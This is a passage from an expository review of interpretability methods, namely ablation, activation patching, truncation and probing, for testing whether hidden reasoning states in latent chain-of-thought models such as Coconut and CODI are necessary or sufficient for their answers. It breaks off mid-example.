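# Necessity and sufficiency tests for hidden reasoning states

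## Hidden reasoning steps and the two questions asked of them

A hidden reasoning step is an internal activation of a language model that seems to carry an intermediate result, such as a subtotal in a sum, which the model never writes down. Many language models solve multi-step problems by writing out their steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Anyone can read those written steps, but a hidden step is a long list of numbers, so researchers need an experiment to find out whether it affects the answer. To test necessity, they remove the step and check whether the model still gives the same answer. To test sufficiency, they copy the step into a run that lacks it and check whether the answer appears. The two tests can give different results for the same step.

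Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* that written reasoning does not always reflect what a model computed, but it still gives people something to monitor for harmful behaviour. When a model reasons in hidden states instead, people have no written steps to monitor.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a position in a sequence. At every position it starts from a vector that represents the token and passes this vector up through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it reads the vectors at earlier positions and writes something at the current one. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts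 add their output to the vector that is already there, so that after layer ℓ

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another by writing to it and reading from it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores. One run through the layers is called a forward pass.

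Elhage and colleagues note that information a layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A number written at layer 5 is therefore usually still present at layer 10, and attention may have copied it to later positions by then. Because an intermediate result can be in several places at once, any claim about a hidden step has to name a layer and a position, and a researcher who overwrites the number in one place may leave a copy in another.

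### Models trained to reason in hidden states

A latent reasoning model is trained to do its intermediate work in vectors instead of words. The two that researchers have studied most are Coconut and CODI.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model reads the question and then a marker that opens the hidden phase. In this phase, each forward pass takes the last hidden state from the previous position as its input vector, whereas an ordinary model would turn that state into a word and read the word back in. Each vector fed back this way is a "thought". After a fixed number of thoughts, a second marker closes the hidden phase, and the model decodes its answer as normal text. Hao and colleagues also tried a classifier that chose when to stop, but a fixed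 count worked about as well and was simpler. The count is six on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths word problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used six thoughts for both Coconut and CODI on every dataset they tested.

Coconut first learns to write out full chains of thought, which training then replaces in stages. In stage k, the trainers replace the first k written steps with k × c thoughts, where c is the number of thoughts per written step. For GSM8K c is two, so the model has six thoughts after three stages, and one further stage removes any text left in the longer solutions. The training loss counts only the text after the thoughts. Using GPT-2, a small model by current standards, Coconut reached 34.1% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 16.5% for a version trained to answer at once and 42.9% for one that wrote out its steps.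 When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained the model in the final format from the start, accuracy was only 14.4%, no better than answering at once.

CODI runs in much the same way, except that a small two-layer network transforms each thought before it goes back in. Its training is quite different. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, use distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the internal states or outputs of another (the teacher). Here a single set of weights plays both parts. As teacher, the model sees the question with a correct written solution and learns to produce that solution and the answer. As student, it sees only the question, generates six thoughts and then answers. The total loss is a weighted sum:

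L = α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(distillation)

The first two terms are ordinary text-prediction losses. The third penalises the absolute difference between the two runs' activations at the colon in "The answer is:", at every layer. This penalty corrects only the student's side. The idea is that the teacher's attention at the colon has gathered information from the whole written solution, which shifts the activation there. The student has no written solution, so it has to produce the same shift from its thoughts.

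With GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% accuracy on GSM8K, close to the 44.1% of a model fine-tuned to write its steps. Without the distillation term, CODI's accuracy fell to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also removed the last step from the teacher's written solutions. Otherwise, the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its activation at the colon would carry little of the reasoning. When they kept the step, accuracy dropped to 31.7%.

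Neither method specifies what any particular thought should contain. Hao and colleagues state that Coconut's loss pushes a thought to help predict what follows, not to compress the written step it replaced. In the original CODI method, the student matches the teacher at a single token that comes after all the thoughts, although *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the match as happening at specific reasoning steps. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the third thought holds, say, the product of two numbers in the question.

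Ordinary language models have hidden steps too. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands may reply "Paris" straight away. It may have formed "France" somewhere in its layers without writing the word, or it may have learned a shortcut from the tower to the city. Hao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yang and colleagues, who built a dataset of such two-hop questions and could recover the intermediate item from the hidden states. These models have no thought position reserved for the step, so researchers have to look for it across layers and across the tokens of the question.

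### Why a readable value may be an unused one

Researchers usually look for hidden reasoning steps with a probe or a logit lens. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as the value of a subtotal. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to an activation from partway through the computation and lists the tokens that would score highest if the computation ended there.

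This kind of readout can look very convincing when applied to latent reasoning models. In one problem from Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test set, someone needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and finishes 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. In a GPT-2 version of Coconut, the top-ranked token was 30 at one hidden state, 40 three states later and 70 two states after that. Shen and colleagues measured this pattern across many problems. When CODI answered correctly and the solution had one intermediate result, that result was among the five highest-scoring tokens of a thought 97.1% of the time. With three intermediate results, the figure was 75.0%.

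None of this shows that the model used the numbers. Later layers read the residual stream through their own projections, and a number can be encoded in a direction that none of those projections picks up, where a probe will still find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses.

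Another difficulty is that a powerful probe can do the computation itself. If an activation encodes the 10 and the 3 separately, a nonlinear probe may learn to multiply them and output a 30 that the model never computed. A common check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A large gap suggests that the information is in the activation, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

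The tools can also miss information. The logit lens relies on an intermediate state already being in the format the output layer uses, which it may not be, and a simple probe can fail on information stored in a complicated form. Readable patterns in latent reasoning models call for particular caution because Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in control models that lack the feedback loop. Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are best for suggesting hypotheses, which then have to be tested with an intervention.

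### One bridge value, two interventions

Consider a problem with a single bridge value, meaning an intermediate result that the solver needs before the final answer is within reach:

*A tray holds 3 rows of 4 eggs. A cook uses 5 of them. How many are left?*

In an invented example, a problem has a bridge value of 12 and an answer of 7. A latent reasoning model with six thoughts answers 7, and the logit lens shows 12 at the second thought. The model's undisturbed processing of the problem is called the clean run.

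To test whether the answer would fail without this step, researchers ablate it. They repeat the clean run but overwrite the second thought with something that does not carry the 12, such as the vector of zeros used by Li and colleagues. They change nothing else, and the model computes its later thoughts and its answer from the altered state. If the answer is no longer 7, the step was necessary in that run; otherwise, it was not.

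Would this step produce the answer where it is otherwise missing? That calls for patching, which involves two runs. Researchers take the second thought from the clean run, here the donor, and write it into the same place in another run, the receiver. A suitable receiver might be this one:

*A tray holds some eggs. A cook uses 5 of them. How many are left?*

Without the patch, the model has no basis for answering 7, because nothing in the text indicates that the tray holds 12 eggs or any other number. This kind of receiver is a neutral context, meaning that it contains no information for or against the value that the patched step carries. If the model answers 7 after the patch, the step was sufficient in that setting.

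The last three words are needed because the number 12 does not make 7 by itself. The receiving run still provided the 5 and the instruction to subtract. Barez and colleagues formally define a component as sufficient if a behaviour occurs when only that component is active. However, their test is to patch the component into a run whose input lacks the target information, and such a run always contributes something of its own. Li and colleagues use "sufficiency" differently, to mean how many hidden steps a model must complete before the correct answer can be decoded, which concerns the length of the computation rather than what any one step carries.

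Now suppose the fourth thought also holds 12. Ablating the second thought alone may change nothing, because the model can take the number from the fourth. Patching the second thought into the neutral context may still produce a 7. In that case, the second thought is sufficient for the answer but not necessary. The model has redundancy, meaning that two or more steps or routes can each supply what the answer requires.

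The second copy need not be another thought. In Coconut and CODI, later positions can still attend to the question, so one of them could multiply the 3 and the 4 again. An answer that survives ablation therefore does not prove that the step was unused in the clean run. The model may well have used it there and had another way to reach the answer once it was removed.

Duplicate values turn up in real readouts. In the crossword problem, the 30 that ranked first at one hidden state also ranked tenth at the state before it, and second at the state just before the 70. The lens cannot show whether the model used any of these copies, or whether one could replace another. Redundancy is also common enough to cause problems for researchers who study circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out a task. Barez and colleagues name redundant pathways as one reason strict necessity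 and sufficiency are hard to establish, and report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to account for.

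## How ablation tests whether a step is needed

When researchers overwrite a thought, as in the egg problem, the thoughts before it stay the same because earlier positions in these models cannot use information from later ones. The model recomputes everything after the overwritten thought.

If researchers overwrote the second thought but copied thoughts three to six from the clean run, those thoughts would still carry any information they had taken from the second, so the removal would be incomplete. Recomputing the later thoughts instead avoids this, but it also gives the model a chance to rebuild what it lost.

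Li and colleagues describe the procedure in the notation of causal modelling. Leaving out random terms, which they controlled, each thought depends on the question and the earlier thoughts, and the answer depends on the question and all the thoughts:

h_t = f_t(h_1, …, h_(t−1), x)

y = g(h_1, …, h_T, x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and T is the number of thoughts, which was six in the experiments. The intervention do(h_t ← h̃_t) replaces the function f_t at one step with a chosen vector h̃_t and leaves all the other functions as they were. The "do" separates setting a value from observing it. Runs in which the second thought happens to be close to zero would probably involve unusual problems, whereas setting it to zero leaves the problem unchanged.

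### What the flip rate counts

Li and colleagues summarise the effect of ablating step t as a flip rate, the share of N problems on which the answer changes:

Flip(t) = (1/N) Σ 1[ỹ_i(t) ≠ y_i]

In this formula, y_i is the model's unaltered answer to problem i, ỹ_i(t) is its answer after the overwrite, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

The test compares the answer after ablation with the model's original answer, which may be wrong. A change from wrong to right therefore counts as a flip, as does a change from one wrong answer to another. This matters for weak models such as the GPT-2 version of CODI, which gets fewer than half of the GSM8K problems right, so most of the answers that could flip were already wrong.

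In an invented example, a model solves 40 of 100 problems. One ablation makes it fail 10 of those and solve 10 others. Another makes it fail 20 and solve no new ones. Both have a flip rate of 0.2, but accuracy stays at 40% in the first case and falls to 20% in the second. The flip rate is the better measure of whether the step influences the output at all, because accuracy doesn't change under the first ablation. To test whether correct answers need the step, researchers should count how many of the originally solved problems the model fails after the ablation.

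### What to write in the step's place

An ablated thought has to be replaced with something, and Li and colleagues tried six replacements. Three are fixed vectors: all zeros, the average of all thoughts (the global mean, μ), and the average of the thoughts at that step (the step mean, μ_t). The other three add random noise to the original thought, the global mean, or the step mean.

Ablation methods differ in what they remove. Adding noise to the original thought leaves the original in place, so a small amount may disturb very little. Replacing the thought with the step mean keeps what thoughts at that position have in common and removes only what was specific to the problem. Replacing it with zeros removes both and gives the model an input unlike any it received in training.

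Li and colleagues report this comparison for a 1B-parameter Llama model trained with CODI. The steps most sensitive under one replacement were generally the most sensitive under the others, although the weaker and noisier replacements tended to cause fewer flips. They used zeros for their main results because zeros need no tuning and can be applied the same way to every model. They acknowledge that zeroing may push the model's activations outside their natural range.

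Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often interventions produce unnatural activations, and what harm this does, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Even mixing two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, then combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. In real networks, three common intervention methods all produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

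Some of these departures are harmless, such as a move along a direction that later layers ignore. Others activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive, which Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. They built a small network with three hidden units, in which a positive total means class A. Natural class A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and natural class B inputs activate none. They then added the average difference between the classes to a class B input. The total rose from 0 to 0.5 and the network classified the input as A, as intended, but all of the increase came from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

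An ablation can go wrong in the same way. A vector of zeros may activate units that no ordinary thought activates, and those units may change the answer. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model needed the 12.

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested Monet, a vision-language model that produces latent vectors before it answers. One version of Monet scored 76% on a set of visual questions, 75% with vectors made from part of an unrelated image, and 78% when it skipped the latent phase altogether. Replacing the latent vectors with zeros lowered the score to 41%, which would have suggested that the model relied heavily on them if this had been the only test.

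Viveiros and colleagues argue that a single uninformative replacement that leaves accuracy intact is enough to show that the model can reach that accuracy without its latent vectors. This seems right. Showing that the vectors are necessary is harder, because when a replacement lowers accuracy, the replacement itself may have caused the drop, rather than the loss of the information in the vectors.

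Skipping the latent phase can, however, disrupt a model more than some replacements do. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested RoT, a model trained to produce 32 latent vectors that match images of written-out solutions. Its accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems was 0.43. Deleting the vectors, or replacing them with random ones of the same length, cut this to 0.01. Yet accuracy was 0.42 with the vectors from a different problem and 0.43 with one fixed set used for every problem. RoT needs familiar vectors in those positions, but which problem they came from seems to make little difference. A researcher who had tried only deletion would have concluded that the model relied on its hidden reasoning.

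Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that measuring how far replacements lie from natural activations and rejecting the distant ones doesn't work well. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, so that they knew which interventions depended on them. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", Liu and Chen tested whether distance could identify which of the interventions that produced the intended answer had done so through a planted pathway. The distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

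Liu and Chen got better results from a check further downstream, in which they forced later units to stay within the range they show in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The check scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their usual range, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. Their interventions were designed to produce a particular answer, so the figures may not carry over to ablation. Still, the results are a reason not to assume the step mean is safe just because it looks closer to the data than zeros do.

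### Single-step results for Coconut and CODI

Li and colleagues zeroed each of the six thoughts in turn in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1B Llama and a 4B Qwen. They tested the models on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

Some thoughts mattered more than others. Flip rates varied from step to step within the same model, and in several cases they peaked in the middle of the sequence. Several models reached flip rates of about 0.1 to 0.2 or more on GSM8K, while most stayed below about 0.1 on CommonsenseQA. Coconut models generally had higher flip rates than CODI models of the same size, especially on GSM8K. Larger models had much lower flip rates, although their steps still differed in importance.

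So even at the more sensitive steps, most answers usually survived the loss of a thought.

Arithmetic may rely more on the thoughts, as Li and colleagues infer from the gap between the datasets, but the form of the answers could also contribute. A slip anywhere in the working of a GSM8K problem changes the final number, while a disturbed model can easily land on the same letter again in CommonsenseQA, which has only five options. The gap between Coconut and CODI is also hard to interpret without knowing whether zeros are equally unnatural for both, and the published comparison of replacements covers only a CODI model.

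A thought may also matter only because a later one used it, so a flip doesn't show that the model read its answer directly from the ablated thought. To trace such indirect effects, Li and colleagues ablated step t and then decoded an answer at a later step s. They measured how much the ablation shifted the model's probabilities for the words of the correct answer, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then averaged the results over problems to get a matrix of each step's influence on later steps.

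When models wrote out their reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps. In the latent models, influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last one. Ablating the second thought in such a model could therefore disrupt the sixth but have little effect on the third.

The result for larger models is the hardest to interpret. They may depend less on their thoughts because they can work out more of the answer while reading the question. They may also depend on them just as much but hold each value in more places, so losing one copy does no harm. A third possibility is that a disturbance of the same size changes fewer correct answers in a stronger model, which tends to get more answers right and may prefer them by a wider margin. Ablating one thought at a time can't separate these explanations.

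### Cutting off every later thought

In truncation, researchers stop the hidden phase after a chosen number of thoughts and make the model answer straight away. This removes every later thought, so the model cannot recover the answer from a second copy of a value in one of them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the marker that ends the hidden phase after zero to five thoughts and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. They measured the first match, which is the smallest number of thoughts after which the model gives its final answer, and the stable match, which is the smallest number after which it gives that answer and keeps it. If a model's answers after zero to six thoughts are 9, 4, 7, 5, 7, 7, 7, the first match is at two thoughts and the stable match is at four.

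Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested models on three datasets. GSM8k-Aug has the GSM8K test problems with a much larger training set. PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles in which the model has to work out which invented category something belongs to, using rules such as "every vumpus is a brimpus". For comparison, they also cut whole steps from the reasoning of models that write it out. The table gives the first match and then the stable match, each as an average percentage of the full reasoning.

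| Base model and dataset | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8k-Aug | 98.1 / 99.3 | 54.4 / 69.0 | 44.2 / 53.6 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 92.0 / 97.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 4.0 |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 45.5 / 47.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, GSM8k-Aug | 89.3 / 90.6 | 19.5 / 22.5 | 30.9 / 37.7 |
| Llama 1B, ProsQA | 71.1 / 74.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| Llama 1B, PrOntoQA | 54.6 / 54.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.7 |

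On the logic puzzles, the latent models almost never needed any thoughts to reach their final answer. This casts doubt on Hao and colleagues' claim that Coconut solves such puzzles by exploring several paths at once in its thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that the models might search while reading the question, or in the thoughts when they have them, but the thoughts are not necessary for the answers. Aswal and colleagues, who removed all the thoughts from a different set of models, likewise found that whether the thoughts are needed depends on the task.

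In the arithmetic experiment, the larger models seem to depend less on their thoughts. Coconut needed an average of about four of its six thoughts before its answer settled with GPT-2, but only between one and two with Llama. CODI needed just over three with GPT-2 and just over two with Llama. Extra copies in later thoughts can't explain these drops, because truncation removes those too. But the larger models might still have two routes to the answer, one through the thoughts and one directly from the question, with truncation forcing them to use the second. I would also put less weight on the Coconut figure for Llama, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe's version reached only 35.7% accuracy, compared with a published 45.3%.

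Truncation can create unnatural conditions too. A model trained to answer after six thoughts may answer badly after two only because it has never had to answer that early. A high stable match is therefore weak evidence that the model needed its later thoughts, but a low one is stronger evidence that it didn't, because the model gave the same answer despite the unfamiliar format.

### Why a rising solved fraction proves little

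Li and colleagues also truncated their models, but they summarised the results differently. For each problem i they found k_i, the smallest number of thoughts after which the model gives the correct answer, and set it to infinity if the model never does. They then calculated the share of problems solved by step k:

S(k) = (1/N) Σ 1[k_i ≤ k]

On CommonsenseQA, S(k) typically rose quickly over the first few thoughts and then levelled off. On GSM8K it often kept rising, in several cases up to the sixth thought.

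S(k) can never fall, because once the model has answered a problem correctly at some step, the problem stays in the count even if the model gets it wrong at every later step. Suppose a model makes an independent guess after each thought and is right 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 30% at every step, so the later thoughts contribute nothing. But the chance that at least one of its first k guesses is right is 1 − 0.7^k, so S(k) rises from 30% at the first thought to 66% at the third and 88% at the sixth.

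Real models' answers change back and forth, though they aren't fresh guesses each time. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results for the GPT-2 version of Coconut on arithmetic, the gap between the first match and the stable match was nearly 15 percentage points. A rise in S(k) shows that the model answered some problems correctly for the first time at that step. To find out whether the later thoughts improve the model's answers, one would plot ordinary accuracy after each k. A flat S(k) does show that the extra thoughts added no newly solved problems.

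A similar difficulty affects experiments that keep a growing number of early latent vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that the flip rate falls as the model keeps more of its first vectors, and takes this as confirmation that the early ones are critical. But keeping more vectors means removing fewer, so the flip rate would probably fall even if all of them mattered equally. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of vectors from different positions.

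An early answer may also be provisional. Li and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions that a model answered "yes" in some sampled runs and "no" in others. At the early thoughts, the model's output probabilities already clearly favored one answer, but a probe on the hidden states found much more support for the other, and that support dropped only at the last thought. So the model may still be settling its decision during the later thoughts, even though truncating before them already yields an answer. However, a probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

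### Models trained to answer in three modes

Coconut and CODI beat models trained to answer at once. This advantage could come from their latent thoughts or from their training, which includes worked solutions that the answer-at-once models never see. To separate these effects, Dilgren and Wiegreffe followed a method by Cywiński and colleagues and trained twelve models that could each answer immediately, after written steps, or after latent thoughts. A special token selected the mode. Because the models were trained to answer without thoughts, this design also avoids the problem of testing them in an unfamiliar format.

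On the logic puzzles, the latent mode always scored within 0.4 percentage points of answering at once. With GPT-2 on ProsQA, for example, Coconut scored 94.2% in both modes. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the two kinds of model separately, Coconut scored 98.0% and the model that answered at once scored 76.0%. Most of that 22-point advantage evidently came from training.

The arithmetic results are less clear. The last column of this table shows the accuracy of models trained for latent reasoning in the usual way.

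| GSM8k-Aug accuracy (%) | At once | Latent thoughts | Written steps | Usual latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 | 33.1 |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 | 35.7 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 42.2 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 | 56.0 |

Only the GPT-2 version of CODI gained much from its thoughts. But learning three modes made all of these models worse at latent reasoning, and the Llama version of CODI lost 22 points. A model that has declined this much is weak evidence of how much the original relied on its thoughts. Cywiński and colleagues trained their own three-mode version of the same model and found that the latent mode scored about 5 points higher than answering immediately, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that it scored 2.4 points lower. I think the three-mode experiment is convincing for the logic puzzles but inconclusive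 for arithmetic.

### What a changed or unchanged answer leaves undecided

When an ablation changes the answer, and several different replacements agree, the model needed something at that step, though it may still be unclear what. Wei and colleagues built CALR to avoid RoT's weakness. Its accuracy on the same 300 problems was 64.3%, and it fell below 2% whether they deleted its latent vectors or swapped in those of another problem, even though the model could still see the question. Only 1.3% of its answers stayed the same after the swap, compared with 98% for RoT. CALR clearly needs vectors that belong to the problem at hand. But Wei and colleagues replaced all 32 vectors at once, so the result doesn't show which vector held a given subtotal, or whether any single one did. It also doesn't show that one vector would be enough to produce the answer in another run.

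An unchanged answer after ablation is more ambiguous than a changed one. The model may never have used the step, a redundant part of the model may have produced the same result, or later components may have compensated for the loss.

Before choosing between these, it helps to check that the test could have detected dependence. Viveiros and colleagues did this with LanteRn, another image model. On its normal training data, accuracy was 79% with informative latent vectors and 78 to 80% with uninformative ones. They then trained a version on images with the relevant region hidden, so that only the latent vectors contained it. Accuracy was then 75% with informative vectors and 59 to 61% with uninformative ones. The same replacements could therefore detect dependence when it existed, which makes the first result much more credible.

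Even a well-checked null result applies only to the problems tested. Grant and colleagues extended their small network to show that an intervention can look harmless in one context but change the answer in another. Real models also vary from task to task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 Coconut models needed none of their thoughts on ProsQA but more than two-thirds of them on arithmetic.

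## How patching tests whether a step is enough

Patching the second thought of the egg problem, which appears to hold 12, into the question about "some eggs" takes three runs. Researchers first run the egg problem (the donor) and save its second thought as a vector. They then run the "some eggs" question (the receiver) unaltered and record the model's answer. Finally, they run the receiver again, replacing its second thought with the saved vector, and the model computes thoughts three to six and the answer from the altered state.

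### Origins in causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, an early form of patching, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually made the model lose the answer. Finally, they reran the noisy prompt with a single hidden state restored to its value from the original run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

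Researchers can use a second prompt for the receiving run instead of adding noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this because it lets researchers choose which information to trace. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" can show where a model handles the landmark, while pairing it with the same sentence in Italian would show where the model represents the language. A patch only reveals states that differ between the two runs, so it misses processing that both prompts share. The paper describes a successful patch as "sufficient to restore" the clean behaviour, which is a narrower claim than that the state produces the behaviour by itself.

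### Measuring recovery

Few patches restore an answer completely, so researchers measure how much of the loss a patch makes good:

recovery = (m_patched − m_unpatched) / (m_clean − m_unpatched)

Here m is any measure of how strongly the model favours the correct answer. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean level. The layer 15 state in Meng and colleagues' experiment had a recovery of 8.7 / 18.6, or about 0.47. Recovery can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the ratio becomes unstable when the unpatched run already does nearly as well as the clean one.

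The choice of m affects how large a patch's effect appears. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the probability of the correct answer, which depends very unevenly on the logits, the scores that the model gives to each token. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, applied both measures to the same patches in GPT-2 XL. The effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times as large as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

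Another option is to compare whole output distributions. Aswal and colleagues used a recovery measure based on the KL divergence:

recovery_KL = 1 − KL(P_clean ‖ P_patched) / KL(P_clean ‖ P_unpatched)

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) ln[P(v) / Q(v)], summed over all tokens v

This is the general formula with m set to minus the divergence from the clean output, which makes the clean level 0. It often agrees with the logit difference, but not when a patch damages the model. Suppose the receiver has 3 rows of 3 eggs, so that its own answer is 4, and a patch makes the model produce an unrelated word. These invented figures assume a vocabulary of three tokens:

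| Run | Probability of 7 | Probability of 4 | Probability of the unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unpatched | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Patched | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The logit difference between 7 and 4 is 2.89 in the clean run, −2.89 in the unpatched run and 0 in the patched run, so the recovery is 0.5. But the patch did not make 7 more likely, and recovery measured by KL divergence is 0. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and suggest checking the two answers' scores separately.

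The KL version has a different weakness. It penalises even irrelevant departures from the clean output, so a patch that restores the 7 but makes the model begin with "There are" would score badly. Aswal and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the fixed words before the answer. Neither version works when a successful patch should produce an answer that differs from the donor's, so researchers instead count how often the expected answer appears.

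### What the receiving run still supplies

The same saved thought can succeed in one receiving run and fail in another. For the donor with 3 rows of 4 eggs, the main choices are:

| Receiving run | Egg example | What it supplies about the 12 | Type of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, one input replaced | 3 rows of 3 eggs | A competing value, 9 | Opposing |
| Same problem, one input removed | "Some eggs" | Nothing | Neutral |
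| Different problem | 2 rows of 5 books | A competing value, 10 | Opposing |
| Direct answer, no reasoning | The original question | The 3 and the 4 | Neither: it supports the 12 |
| Other routes blocked | The original question, with its numbers hidden | Nothing, if the block is complete | Neutral |

In an opposing context, the patched 12 conflicts with another value, which the model may hold in several thoughts and can recompute from the question. If the patch still changes the answer, this is strong evidence that the model can use the step. If it doesn't, the step may have held the right value but been overridden by the other one. Aswal and colleagues patched into an opposing context, a problem from the same dataset with a different answer, so low recovery in their tests does not show that a thought was empty.

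A neutral context removes the competition but is harder to create. Noise was meant to hide the subject without suggesting another one, but it can also disrupt the parts of the model that would use the restored state. Zhang and Nanda showed this with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" and then restored the output of one group of attention heads. Recovery was 1.04 when they had replaced the name with "Mary" but only 0.49 when they had used noise, because later heads no longer attended to the names in the usual way. If there is too little noise, the model can recover the answer without a patch.

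Direct-answer runs are even more favourable. Two studies of ordinary language models, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), patch states from written reasoning into such runs. The receiver has the whole question, so a patch might supply the missing number or only help the model work it out. To separate these possibilities, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) proposes taking the donor state from a different question. If the patch still helps, it can't be doing so by carrying over the original problem's numbers, although the model can still read them in the receiver's question.

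Researchers can also keep the question unchanged and block the routes by which its information reaches the answer. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) cut off the answer position of a small CODI model from all the model's thoughts and the markers around them, then reopened one source at a time. This doesn't involve a donor, but it is a similar test of whether one source is enough when the others are unavailable. They also swapped states between problems that had the same last input.

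All five receivers supply something, and even the neutral one supplies a 5 and an instruction to subtract. A step is therefore sufficient only given the rest of the receiver's context, and a claim of sufficiency is incomplete unless the researcher says what that context supplied.

### When the patched state already holds the answer

Suppose the saved thought holds the final answer, 7, as well as the intermediate value, 12. Patching it into the "some eggs" run would then produce the right answer even if the model did no subtraction afterwards. The result would look like evidence for a hidden intermediate step, but the patch would only have copied a finished answer from one run to another.

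If researchers copy the last layer's state at the position where the model produces its answer, recovery for that token is always 1, because the unembedding matrix reads nothing else. Meng and colleagues found strong effects there and called them unsurprising. Earlier states can also be sufficient because they already contain the results of previous steps, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the pair raises the score of "Prize". If the receiving prompt is random words, only the neuron's output is sufficient by itself, because it already reflects the detection of both words.

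Word order can rule out this kind of answer leakage. A state can't hold the answer if it comes before the last operation in the question, because earlier positions can't use later words. Thoughts in Coconut and CODI come after the whole question, so any of them could hold the answer.

The recombination test deals with this by giving the receiver a different last operation. Consider two invented problems:

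*Ann has 3 red marbles and 4 blue ones. She doubles her collection. How many does she have?*

*Ben has 2 red marbles and 3 blue ones. He loses 1. How many does he have?*

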